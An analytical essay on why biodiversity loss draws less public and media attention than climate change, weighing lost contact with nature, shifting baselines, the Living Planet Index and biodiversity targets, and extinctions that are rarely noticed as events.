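If people overlook biodiversity loss because they don't encounter it, one would expect them to overlook climate change too, since nobody perceives the planet's average temperature. The explanation therefore works only if people experience the climate through weather but have no similar experience of wildlife decline.

Someone who moves from a village to a city no longer encounters skylarks but still feels the heat. Even people with no interest in the atmosphere notice hot weather, so it gives them the kind of incidental contact with climate that most city dwellers no longer have with wildlife. In France, even coverage of biodiversity now peaks during heatwaves.

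Still, someone has to connect a heatwave with climate change, and many French news reports on heatwaves apparently don't. Soga and Gaston (2026), in *Reconnecting People to Nature Across Society to Shape the Future of Biodiversity*, cite a study in which striking climate-related events increased attention only among political parties that already had environmental protection as a core priority. Weather alone doesn't keep attention high either, since climate coverage has fallen in recent years while warming has continued.

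Losing contact with nature thus reduces attention to biodiversity loss more than attention to climate change, but the difference is one of degree. Weather makes people notice climate change mainly because scientists, journalists and campaigners have taught them to see the connection. They could in principle teach people to see a summer with few butterflies as a sign of biodiversity loss, although an absence is harder to point out.

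### The wrong dates

The timing doesn't fit the theory well. Pyle places the main break with nature after the Second World War, when people left the countryside for the city, and the decline of nature in English-language culture goes back at least to 1950. But in the newspapers that Legagneux and colleagues studied, the gap between coverage of climate change and biodiversity opened only in 2000. Half a century of lost contact should have reduced coverage of biodiversity in the 1990s too.

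The gap went from nothing to eightfold in 16 years. A delayed effect of lost contact with nature would have appeared more slowly, because people who grew up indoors take decades to replace those who grew up outside. Opportunities for contact did not suddenly collapse in these years either. Cazalis and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2020 the distance to the nearest area with little human impact shrank in parts of Europe and North America.

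Loss of contact with wildlife also cannot explain why attention to climate rose, as it did in Google searches from 2007. At most, it could explain why interest in biodiversity did not rise at the same time, since people with more everyday experience of wildlife might have responded more strongly to the same news.

### People who still have the contact

If lack of contact is the cause, people who work or spend their free time among wild species, such as farmers and fishers, should be more attentive to their decline. Soga and Gaston's review of different professions reports that farmers who feel more connected to nature grow a wider variety of crops, keep more wild vegetation along the edges of fields and use fewer chemicals. In Israel, for example, farmers who felt more connected to nature showed more support for leaving strips of natural vegetation and cutting the use of harmful chemicals.

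These results are as much evidence against a simple contact theory as for it. All of these people farm for a living, so contact alone is unlikely to explain why some care so much more than others. Money also limits what farmers can do, because one who notices that the lapwings have gone may still be unable to afford to leave a field unsprayed.

Even people who work with nature every day don't reliably notice how much of it has gone. According to Soga and Gaston, many farmers and fishers judge the present against an already depleted past, a problem known as the shifting baseline. Fishers can't tell from this year's catch what they would have caught a century ago.

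Farmers also have less contact with nature than they used to. Many now work in soundproofed, air-conditioned cabs with the radio on, and they increasingly use sensors instead of walking the fields. A farmer's inattention could therefore result from this lost contact, or it could show that even close contact doesn't always make people notice. Existing studies do not separate the two explanations. Ecologists may also be doing less fieldwork as they rely more on large datasets and remote sensing.

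Birdwatchers fit the theory better. In an American study, they were more likely than other people to improve wildlife habitat on public land and to campaign for wildlife recreation. Hunters did about as much for conservation as birdwatchers. But birdwatchers chose their hobby, and hunters have a practical interest in having animals to hunt. Neither example shows that ordinary people would start to follow what happens to a species if they encountered it in their daily lives.

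Comparisons between countries also give the theory little support. Sweden and Denmark are among the most urban countries in Europe, yet concern about nature there is slightly above the European average. Swedes and Danes may spend more time outdoors than other city dwellers. If so, living in a city is a poor measure of lost contact, and the worldwide figures on urbanisation are weaker evidence of it than they seem.

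Journalists' own contact with nature may matter most for news coverage, because a few thousand reporters and editors decide how much space biodiversity gets. A European study cited by Soga and Gaston found that journalists' personal experiences at the coast were among the strongest influences on their engagement with marine issues. There is still too little research on journalists to tell whether they have lost contact with wildlife, let alone whether they did so around 2000.

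## Forgetting how much there used to be

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline in a 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries biologists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later change against that baseline. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and it takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. Each generation may correctly measure the decline in its own time while the profession loses sight of most of the total decline.

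Official targets can go wrong in the same way. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea whose wildlife has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee drew up restoration objectives for it using data from the previous ten years, and did not consider restoring the fish communities.

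Baselines can shift even among people who stay in contact with nature. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in the Brazilian fishing town of Arraial do Cabo, 73% of older beach-net fishers recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners who fished the same water thought it was naturally rare. Some of the fish that are now the main catch there were once used only as bait, or not at all, but beginners can't tell that from what they catch today.

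*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,018 people's impressions of changes in fish species, water quality and natural habitat with measurements in a new district of Harbin, in north-east China. The number of fish species in the local river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020 as the water became cleaner and the authorities restocked it. In most cases, direct contact with nature did not give people an accurate understanding of these changes, but those who took an interest in local nature and stayed longer on each visit did better. People can also miss a recovery, and those who don't know that the river has improved may see little point in asking for further improvement.

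### A worked example

Suppose a population of 10,000 birds falls by 1% a year. The share left after *n* years is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is 74% after 30 years and 40% after 90. Three generations, each watching for 30 years, would see this:

| Generation | Birds at the start | Birds at the end | Loss in its own time | Loss since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | 10,000 | 7,397 | 26% | 26% |
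| Parents | 7,397 | 5,472 | 26% | 45% |
| Children | 5,472 | 4,047 | 26% | 60% |

Each generation loses about a quarter of the birds it started with, which is noticeable but hardly a collapse, and nobody sees the full 60% loss. If the children later try to restore the numbers they knew when they were young, they will aim for 5,472 birds and stop with 45% of the original population still missing.

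The example assumes that people remember accurately for 30 years and pass nothing on. If someone's idea of normal instead comes from five years ago, the decline they perceive will never exceed about 5%. And if grandparents describe what they saw and their grandchildren believe them, the youngest generation can know about the whole loss.

### Never knowing and no longer remembering

Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguish two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, young people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change have forgotten it and believe things were always as they are now. Better communication between old and young could correct generational amnesia, but it would do little where the old have forgotten too.

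Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted:

- Biological data must show that the animals or plants really did change.
- Any changes that people perceive must be consistent with those data.

If both conditions hold and perceptions differ with age or experience, the cause may be generational amnesia. If people think the past was like the present, the cause may be personal amnesia.

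The conditions matter because old people's memories can be wrong. A fisher of 70 may remember an abundance of fish that never existed, which psychologists call a memory illusion, and a young colleague who reports no decline would then be right. People may also fail to notice a change as it happens (change blindness), which is different from forgetting it.

### Fishers, dolphins and sparrows

One survey covered 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young ones did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Part of that difference would appear even if fish populations had been stable, because someone who has fished for 50 years has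 had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 25. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers in that part of the Gulf also tended to perceive a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did. Many of the younger fishers could not have remembered 1970, so the older ones had apparently not passed on all they knew.

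The Yangtze is a starker case. Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010) reports that in 2008 the conservation scientist Samuel Turvey and colleagues interviewed 599 people in fishing communities along the river. They asked about the baiji, a river dolphin that a 2006 search had failed to find, and the Chinese paddlefish, which could grow to seven metres. Among those who had started fishing after 1996, over 70% had never heard of the paddlefish and 23% had never heard of the baiji, even when the interviewers showed them pictures and used the local names. Turvey met old men who explained how to catch a paddlefish or cook a baiji, sitting a few metres from fishermen of 30 or 40 who did not know what animals they meant.

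This is better evidence of generational amnesia than most, because it is much easier to establish whether an animal ever lived in the river than how many there were. The decline is also well documented. *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems* lists the paddlefish as possibly extinct and the baiji as probably so. The baiji featured in legends and conservationists debated it a lot, whereas hardly anyone campaigned for the paddlefish. According to Mongabay, this probably explains why people forgot the paddlefish faster. If so, publicity can help people remember a species after it has disappeared from the river.

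However, a shifted baseline can explain inattention only if it affects what people care about as well as what they know. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) tested this with large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. Older people were more likely to have an accurate sense of how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining, and more likely to support action to conserve them, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). The study did not find the same pattern for the cuckoo. If older people were just fonder of birds in general, they would presumably have been more supportive of conserving cuckoos too, so knowledge of the decline may well have made some difference. A few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning that they knew how common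 the birds were now but remembered no change.

### Where the baseline held

Professionals may be less prone to forgetting than Pauly feared. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021) reports interviews with 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. Experience had no significant effect on their estimates of the current and highest past numbers of six species, or on how many birds they thought there should be. A sample of 44 could easily miss a small effect, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter in practice. British birds are unusually well counted, so newcomers can look up the past numbers that older colleagues remember.

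Some communities without such records also seem to keep their baseline. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 210 residents of two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees had become easier or harder to find since they were children. The answers did not differ by age, even in the community beside a badly degraded forest. Elders there may have taught the young what the forest used to contain, or the trees may never have become scarce for the people who use them, since they also commonly grow in small orchards. The researchers had satellite data on forest loss but no counts of the trees themselves, so it is hard to say whether the trees had declined at all.

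Such exceptions are in the minority. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 showed a higher baseline among older people. The review counted results regardless of their size, and most of the studies lacked detailed data on the past environment, so few could have met Papworth's conditions in full. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. Only five concerned biodiversity loss itself, of which three showed a higher baseline among older people and two were unclear. The theory is therefore well supported for fish stocks, but there is little evidence about how city dwellers remember birds, insects or wild flowers.

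### What the young can name

Several recent studies use knowledge of species as a proxy for baselines. In *From nature experience to pro-conservation action*, Tanja Straka and colleagues showed 600 people in Germany photographs of 12 common plants, birds and butterflies. Adolescents aged 15 to 17 correctly named 5.87 on average, adults aged 18 to 29 named 6.38, and older adults named 8.09. The hardest was the small tortoiseshell butterfly, which only 2.8% of adolescents could name, compared with 21.8% of older adults. The young went to parks about as often as older adults, so the number of visits can't explain the gap, but they may have been doing different things there.

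These results are suggestive at best. The adolescents came from ten Berlin schools and the adults mostly from mailing lists and social media, so neither group represents the country. A larger problem is that people keep learning. A boy who can't tell a tortoiseshell butterfly from a peacock at 16 may know both at 50, so the same age gap could appear in every generation without any knowledge being lost. For *Young adults in eastern Germany know dandelion and sparrows*, Naaf and Kernecker (2026) asked 463 adults in rural Saxony to list the wild plants and birds of the surrounding farmland. Knowledge increased with age up to about 50, and people over 45 thought of skylarks and cornflowers more readily. But they consider the evidence for a real decline between generations very limited.

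Researchers have to test people of the same age in different years to separate ageing from a change between generations. Straka and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which pupils aged 11 to 13 knew 15% less about vertebrates in 2018 than pupils of that age had in 2006. This is better evidence that knowledge is falling, but it still isn't evidence about baselines, because a pupil can recognise a skylark without knowing that there used to be far more of them.

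### Getting used to the heat

People also forget what the weather used to be like. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly this happens using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared the number of posts about weather in each county and week with that week's temperature, the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week, and the temperatures of the preceding 15 years.

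People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but if the same unusual temperatures returned every year, the extra posts disappeared after about five years. The posting patterns suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. These figures are for cold weather. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, but those estimates are less precise.

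People might have stopped mentioning the temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold worsened the mood of these posts even after five to ten years of exposure, so people had apparently stopped remarking on temperatures that still bothered them.

Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to projections for a high-emissions scenario. In these projections, the United States is much hotter by the end of the century than it was in 1981–2010. But the average year is only slightly warmer than what people would be used to by then, and 26% of years are cooler.

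The study covers only average temperatures. Floods, storms and wildfires may be harder to get used to, and people can stop posting about warm weather and still worry about the climate. Still, it shows that a baseline can shift in the same people within a few years, not only from one generation to the next.

### Forgetting with and without a record

Shifting baselines therefore don't explain well why biodiversity loss gets less attention than climate change. If anything, people's baseline for weather seems to shift faster. Fishers in the Gulf of California still remembered catches from decades earlier, while Americans on Twitter got used to unusual temperatures in about five years. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured very different things, but it doesn't suggest that warming should be harder to forget than biodiversity loss.

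Soga and Gaston's review offers some evidence that people forget the past state of natural resources more than the past climate. Older people had the higher baseline in 22 of 23 measures of natural resource depletion, most of them about fish, but in only 24 of 42 measures of climate. Of the other climate measures, 11 were unclear and seven pointed the opposite way. Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers, who were often looking for this effect, may have left negative results unpublished. Many of the climate studies also come from poor countries, where farmers have good reason to keep track of the rain because their harvests depend on it.

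A more convincing difference is in the records that can correct people's forgetting. Scientists and governments compare global temperature with the preindustrial period, a baseline that stays the same however used to the heat people become. Someone who finds this summer normal can still read that the world is more than a degree warmer than in preindustrial times. For wildlife, the published baselines often start late. The Living Planet Index begins in 1970, so its figure of 73% leaves out everything people had destroyed before then, and the Dogger Bank objectives went back only ten years. For most species nobody was counting at all. People forget both kinds of change, but forgetting reduces attention to biodiversity loss more because there are fewer records to correct it.

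Shifting baselines explain the timing of the gap in newspaper coverage no better than lost contact with nature does. Baselines have been shifting for as long as people have been depleting fish and forests, and nothing suggests that memories of wildlife suddenly got worse around 2000, when the gap opened. Shifting baselines can still help explain why both problems get less attention than their scale warrants, and why people accept a countryside or sea that their great-grandparents would have found empty.

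## Why biodiversity has no single number

Biodiversity has no figure like global temperature that people can check their memories against. Many conservationists would like a single number to represent the state of the whole problem in public debate, and some expect it would bring biodiversity more attention.

### What the climate figure rests on

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to spread it around the globe, so a tonne from a power station in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from cars in Peru. Scientists can express other greenhouse gases as equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under UN reporting rules, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes, because it traps about 28 times as much heat over a century. All these gases raise one quantity, the average temperature at the earth's surface. Several research groups calculate it separately from measurements on land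 and at sea, and their results usually agree to within a tenth or two of a degree.

The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about 0.45C. Governments can use this figure to estimate how much a single chimney adds to global warming, and roughly how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit while staying below a given temperature.

The climate figure leaves a lot out. A tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide if its warming effect is measured over 20 years instead of a century, so the conversion depends partly on convention. The Arctic has warmed several times as fast as the global average, and carbon dioxide also makes the sea more acidic, which temperature doesn't measure. Still, cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne slows warming wherever it happens.

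### No exchange rate for forests

The effect of habitat loss on biodiversity depends heavily on where it happens. Clearing a hectare of forest in Madagascar, where most species are found nowhere else, can reduce global biodiversity far more than clearing a hectare in Finland. Planting trees in Finland does not help lemurs that lose their habitat in Madagascar.

There is also no accepted rate for exchanging one biodiversity loss for another, whereas one tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same as any other. England has come closer than most countries to setting such a rate. Since 2024, most developers there have had to compensate for the habitat they destroy, using units based on its area, type and condition. But the rules give less credit for compensation far from the site, and they treat irreplaceable habitats such as ancient woodland separately because no number of units could make up for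 losing them.

Even with a common unit, someone would have to decide what to measure, because different aspects of biodiversity can change in opposite directions. Suppose settlers bring 20 foreign plant species to an island, and five native species that grew nowhere else die out. The island now has 15 more plant species, but the world has five fewer.

Researchers therefore use several indicators. Besides the Living Planet Index, WWF lists the Red List Index, which tracks changes in species' risk of extinction, and the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares what remains of a region's biodiversity with preindustrial conditions. It also lists records of extinctions, which now happen at least 100 times as fast as before humans. All four indicators show a decline, so campaigners could publicise any one of them without misrepresenting the overall trend. WWF has done roughly that with the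 Living Planet Index since 1998.

### How the Living Planet Index works

The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of vertebrates. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, went through the method and its computer code in detail. In simplified form, the calculation runs:

1. For each population, researchers estimate its size in every year between the first count and the last, filling in the years when nobody counted.
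2. They divide each year's size by the previous year's. A population that doubles gets a ratio of 2, and one that halves gets 0.5.
3. They average the ratios for each year, first within species, then within groups such as birds, and then across groups and regions. Groups and regions with more species get more weight.
4. They set the index at 1 in 1970 and multiply it by each year's average ratio in turn. By 2022 it had reached 0.27, which is a decline of 73%.

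The average is a geometric mean, so the average of two ratios is the square root of their product.

| Population | At the start | At the end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 100 | 190 | 1.9 |
| Both together | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

The total number of animals has not changed, but an index based on the geometric mean of the two populations' changes would fall by 56%, because the square root of 0.1 × 1.9 is about 0.44. Population B would have to grow tenfold, to 1,000, to offset the decline in A. If instead A had halved to 50 and B had doubled to 200, the total would have risen from 200 to 250 while the index stayed at 1.

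A good reason to calculate the index this way is that a simple count of animals would hide how close population A is to disappearing when B is doing well. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* describes the geometric mean as sensitive to change and notes that populations shrink before species die out, so the index can give early warning of extinctions.

Many readers nevertheless mistake the result for a count. In the headline of its article on the 2022 edition, the World Economic Forum wrote that animal populations had dropped 69% since 1970, and it used the word "average" only in the text. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, gives worse examples, such as headlines that reported that 73% of species have gone extinct. Almost as many populations in the index grew (43%) as declined (50%).

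Readers also cannot follow the index from one edition to the next as they can follow global temperature, because each edition adds populations and recalculates the whole line back to 1970. The latest edition, for example, has 38% more African species than the one before. The reported decline rose from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in the 2024 edition and stayed at 73% in 2026, but according to Ritchie, almost none of that change happened in the wild in those years.

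### Zeros and a viper

Toszogyova and colleagues argue that the method exaggerates the decline, mainly because of how it handles counts of zero. A ratio with a zero in it is either zero or undefined, so the index adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in the series. A population that goes from 100 animals to none then appears to fall about a hundredfold. If the index added 0.1% instead, the fall would be about a thousandfold. Zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the beginning, because people rarely start monitoring a population where there are no animals. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the global decline shrank from 67% to 48% and the decline on land from 63% to 29%, while the decline at sea hardly changed.

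They also object to including populations that have been counted only a few times. Suppose a wood always has three animals, but counting errors make one pair of surveys show a rise from three to five and another a fall from three to one. The errors are equally large, yet the geometric mean of the two ratios is about 0.75, so the index drops by a quarter although the number of animals hasn't changed.

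Where data are thin, a single population can have a large effect. In the version they examined, four yearly counts of one declining viper population in the 1970s represented all the reptiles and amphibians on land in Europe, northern Asia and North Africa. Removing those counts changed the calculated trend for the region's land animals from a decline to an increase.

*Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, by McRae, Marconi and colleagues, is the index team's reply. The team had already dropped the viper. The index also normally limits any one-year change to a factor of ten, but the critics had switched that limit off. The team keeps the zeros because some are real local extinctions, which an index of wildlife should not ignore. Removing zeros and sparse records as the critics suggest would also discard 79% of the land populations from Central and South America,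 but only 21% of those from North America. The remaining data would mostly come from places where wildlife has recently declined less.

Their best evidence is against the claim that a few populations in the 1970s drag the whole index down. They recalculated the index from 1980, 1990 and 2000, and the average decline was between 2.5% and 2.8% a year each time. The same calculation also shows how much the headline figure depends on the starting year. In the data for the 2024 edition, the decline to 2020 is 72% from 1970 but 40% from 2000.

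Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova, in *Reply to*, an earlier version of this response, accepted that they cannot show that real declines are milder than the index suggests. But they pointed out that its main choices, on zeros, sparse records and weighting, all make the decline steeper. Weighting can have a large effect. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, found a decline of 58% between 1970 and 2012 with weights for the number of species, and 20% without them. The weights keep well-studied European and North American animals from dominating the average, but they also give a lot of influence to the few tropical populations that anyone has counted.

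The critics make a good case for treating zeros separately, and the index's team also makes a good case that throwing out tropical data would create a new bias. Neither side can settle how large the decline is, because nobody has a complete count to compare the index with. The index may even understate the decline, since animals that vanished when farmers cleared unexplored land never entered the database. A similar dispute about global temperature would be much easier to resolve, because researchers can check one set of measurements against another.

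### Twenty extinctions a year

In *A biodiversity target based on species extinctions*, Rounsevell, Harfoot and colleagues (2020) proposed a counterpart to the 2C limit on warming. Their target is to keep extinctions below 20 a year over the next century, across all the animals, plants and fungi that scientists have described. Gregory, a co-author who works for the British bird charity RSPB, explains that the 20 comes from applying a rate of ten extinctions per million species per year to the about two million described species.

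The case for this target is largely about attention. Paula Harrison, another co-author, argued in a 2020 statement from her research centre, UKCEH, that the climate debate had shown how a widely understood indicator can inspire public support and demand for action. The twenty targets that governments set in 2010 had done little to prevent losses, and the co-authors blamed this partly on failing to make politicians and the public notice the loss of species. Extinction is easy to understand, and people already worry about it.

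Extinctions are much harder to track than temperature. Climate scientists announce each year's temperature the following January, but the record of extinctions is incomplete and often decades late. Biologists have recorded fewer than two a year on average since 1500, so the world would seem to be meeting the target easily. Gregory suggests using the number of Critically Endangered species to measure progress in the meantime, but this proxy loses some of the simplicity that made the target attractive.

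Purvis (2020), in *A single apex target for biodiversity would be bad news*, made the more basic objection that no single target can achieve two distinct goals, conserving nature for its own sake and conserving it for the services it provides. A farmer's harvest may depend on a few common kinds of bee, while a rare beetle on one mountain contributes nothing to it. A pollination target would protect the bees but not the beetle, while an extinction target would protect the beetle but allow the bees to decline by 95%, as long as none of their species died out.

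Rounsevell's co-authors agree that their target could not guide policy alone, and they also want targets for population size and habitat condition. The remaining disagreement is about what happens when one target is much more prominent than the rest. Purvis's objection is strong if governments direct their money to whatever the famous number measures. But it does not contradict Harrison's claim, because a number could be a poor guide to conservation and still get people's attention.

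### Twenty-three targets

Governments did not choose a single target. In December 2022, the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026) calls the "Paris Agreement for nature". Its mission is to halt and reverse biodiversity loss by 2030. It has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030, including these:

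- conserve 30% of land and sea
- restore 30% of degraded ecosystems
- halve the rate at which invasive species arrive
- halt the extinctions that people cause

The first of these, with its slogan "30 by 30", is the closest the framework has to a famous number. But it measures what governments do, and a country could meet much of it by protecting land that nobody wanted to farm, such as desert or ice.

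Governments track progress with a set of indicators that they agreed on in 2022 and updated in February 2025 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*, 2025). A small group of "headline" indicators ranks highest. The Living Planet Index was a headline indicator under the previous plan but is now a lower-ranked "component" indicator. IUCN NL's *The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* explains that where measurements are hard to get, governments answer yes-or-no questions about whether they have a policy.

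Many countries still have few numbers to report. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (July 2026) shows that 68% of reporting countries supplied some figures for the target on extinctions, but only 18% did for the target on the effects of climate change. Yet the climate target had the best overall score of the first ten. The score combines governments' assessments of their own progress with trends in the available indicators, and does not account for how many countries supplied figures. Countries also report on their own national targets, which are often weaker than the global ones.

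The final assessment came out in October 2026. Nearly 90% of the parties had set national targets and over 70% had submitted reports, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). Fewer than half of the national targets that governments had assessed were on track. Two weeks later, at COP17 in Yerevan, governments completed their first joint review of the framework and noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they acted much faster, as Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports. Journalists can report that governments are behind on most of the targets they assessed, but they have no single figure like 1.5C to put in a headline.

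### Which came first, the number or the attention?

The lack of a single metric clearly distinguishes biodiversity from climate. But if it caused the attention gap, climate's number should have become prominent shortly before the gap opened. The temperature limits became political targets in stages:

- In the 1970s, the economist William Nordhaus suggested 2C as a rough limit, on the grounds that more warming would take the climate outside its natural range.
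- In 1996, the environment ministers of the European Union adopted 2C as their limit.
- In 2009, the Copenhagen Accord recognised 2C, and a year later in Cancún governments made it a formal goal of the UN climate talks.
- In 2015, the Paris Agreement set the goal of staying well below 2C and trying to stay below 1.5C.

The gap between newspaper coverage of climate change and biodiversity opened in 2000, about a decade before governments worldwide accepted the 2C target, and the 1.5C target came later still. Only the European target came early enough that it could explain the gap. If it had been the main cause, British newspapers should have turned to climate before American and Canadian ones, since Britain was then in the EU, but the pattern was similar in all three countries.

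Scientists were already publishing global temperature records in the 1980s, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, contained both a temperature record and factors for converting other gases into carbon dioxide. Climate thus had its metric throughout the 1990s, when newspapers covered the two problems about equally, so the measurements alone don't seem to explain why climate later drew more coverage. The targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set legal limits on rich countries' emissions in the common unit, fit the dates better. But governments and industries also fought over the protocol for years, and newspapers may have been covering that fight.

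Biodiversity has had numbers and single targets too. WWF first published the Living Planet Index two years before the gap opened. In 2002, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on one overall target, to significantly reduce the rate of loss by 2010, and the gap widened throughout those years. These examples are a weak test of what a good metric could do, because the target contained no figure and the index is easy to misunderstand. They do show that a number that fits in a headline isn't enough. The million-species figure reached a huge audience in 2019, but there is little evidence that it kept people's attention for long.

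Poor measurement of biodiversity may be partly a result of low attention, as well as a cause of it. Governments don't negotiate over half a degree of warming unless climate change already matters to them. Small island states campaigned for years to get 1.5C into the Paris Agreement, and the IPCC wrote its 2018 report on 1.5C because governments asked for it in Paris. Monitoring also costs money, and a problem that already has political support is more likely to get funding. Countries that can't supply figures for the biodiversity targets often blame a lack of funds and trained staff.

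Once a metric exists, it can presumably draw more attention to a problem, for instance by letting journalists check a government's promises against a known threshold. But this effect has limits. In 2024, the world's average temperature exceeded 1.5C above preindustrial levels for a full calendar year for the first time, and climate coverage worldwide fell by 14% the following year. One hot year does not breach the Paris goal, which refers to a longer average, and other news may have pushed climate aside. Still, if a famous number were enough to hold people's attention, coverage should have risen after the world crossed it.

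## Why extinctions are rarely felt as events

Peaks in newspaper coverage coincide with known events much more often for climate change than for biodiversity, so a shortage of events may help explain why biodiversity loss gets less attention. A felt event happens at a particular time, and people experience it or see it reported and recognise it as part of the problem, as they may with a heatwave. People almost never learn of an extinction when it happens, so it is rarely felt as an event, even though it is final and easy to understand.

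### Thirty years to declare a bird extinct

The last member of a species usually dies unseen, and anyone who saw it could not know it was the last. Official recognition of the extinction comes later. The cause may be decades old by the time the last member dies. If loggers fell most of a forest, long-lived birds may survive in the fragments for years while raising too few young to replace themselves.

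The slender-billed curlew, a greyish-brown wading bird with a long curved bill, bred in western Siberia and Kazakhstan and wintered around the Mediterranean. Most of the dates below come from *Slender-billed Curlew Officially Declared Extinct* (2025), a press release from the UN convention on migratory species (CMS).

- **Mid-twentieth century:** the bird was probably already scarce.
- **1979:** governments listed it for protection when they signed the convention.
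- **September 1994:** a new agreement called for 30 countries to cooperate in saving the remaining birds, which biologists put at about 50.
- **25 February 1995:** observers at Merja Zerga, a lagoon in Morocco, made the last confirmed sighting.
- **June 1995:** a new treaty on the waterbirds of Africa and Eurasia included the curlew as a priority species.
- **November 2024:** news outlets reported a study that put the probability of extinction at about 96%.
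- **10 October 2025:** IUCN listed the species as extinct.

More than 30 years passed between the last confirmed sighting of the slender-billed curlew and its listing as extinct. In some of those years, possible sightings raised false hopes. Rare Bird Alert's *Slender billed Curlew Declared Extinct* describes a small curlew in Northumberland in May 1998 that many birdwatchers identified as the species. It entered the official list of British birds after a long assessment, but a later review overturned the record. Another possible sighting, in Hungary in 2001, was never confirmed.

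Biologists have good reasons to wait before declaring a species extinct. If they give up too early, conservationists may withdraw their support from birds that are still alive, but if they wait too long, money goes to a species that no longer exists. Graeme Buchanan, who led the 2024 study, gave this as the reason for a formal assessment, according to Focusing on Wildlife's *Slender-billed curlew, a bird last photographed in 1995, is likely extinct*. His team reviewed every known sighting, past surveys and the likely effects of each threat. They concluded that the curlew had probably died out in the mid-1990s, so it may already have been extinct when governments signed the 1995 treaty promising to protect it.

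The October 2025 listing was a database update. Artensterben's *Slender-billed curlew* reports that IUCN moved eight animal species and one plant into the "extinct" category at once. Journalists who covered the curlew had to explain why a bird last seen in 1995 was news, and they had no clear culprit to name. CMS says hunting and habitat loss were almost certainly major factors, but that the immediate cause is not fully known.

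The passenger pigeon's extinction is a rare exception. Mongabay-India's *Declining vulture population can cause a health crisis* (2018) mentions the last of the species, a captive bird called Martha, who was found dead in her cage at Cincinnati Zoo in September 1914. Her name and the date and place of her death are known only because she happened to live in a zoo.

### Temperatures or a frozen lake

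Sudden changes may be easier to notice than gradual ones, even when the underlying trend is the same. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They told American participants about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake, and then showed each participant one of two graphs. One graph showed the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other showed whether the lake froze in each of those winters. The researchers generated both data sets so that the trends were equally strong.

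Participants rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake graph gave an average of 7.5, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. In a second experiment, which used real records from five lakeside places, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had risen more than the other group did, although only the other group had seen temperatures.

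Across these experiments, with 799 participants, the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This is a moderate effect, and a large one for a change of graph. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the lake graph gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of those who saw the temperature graph.

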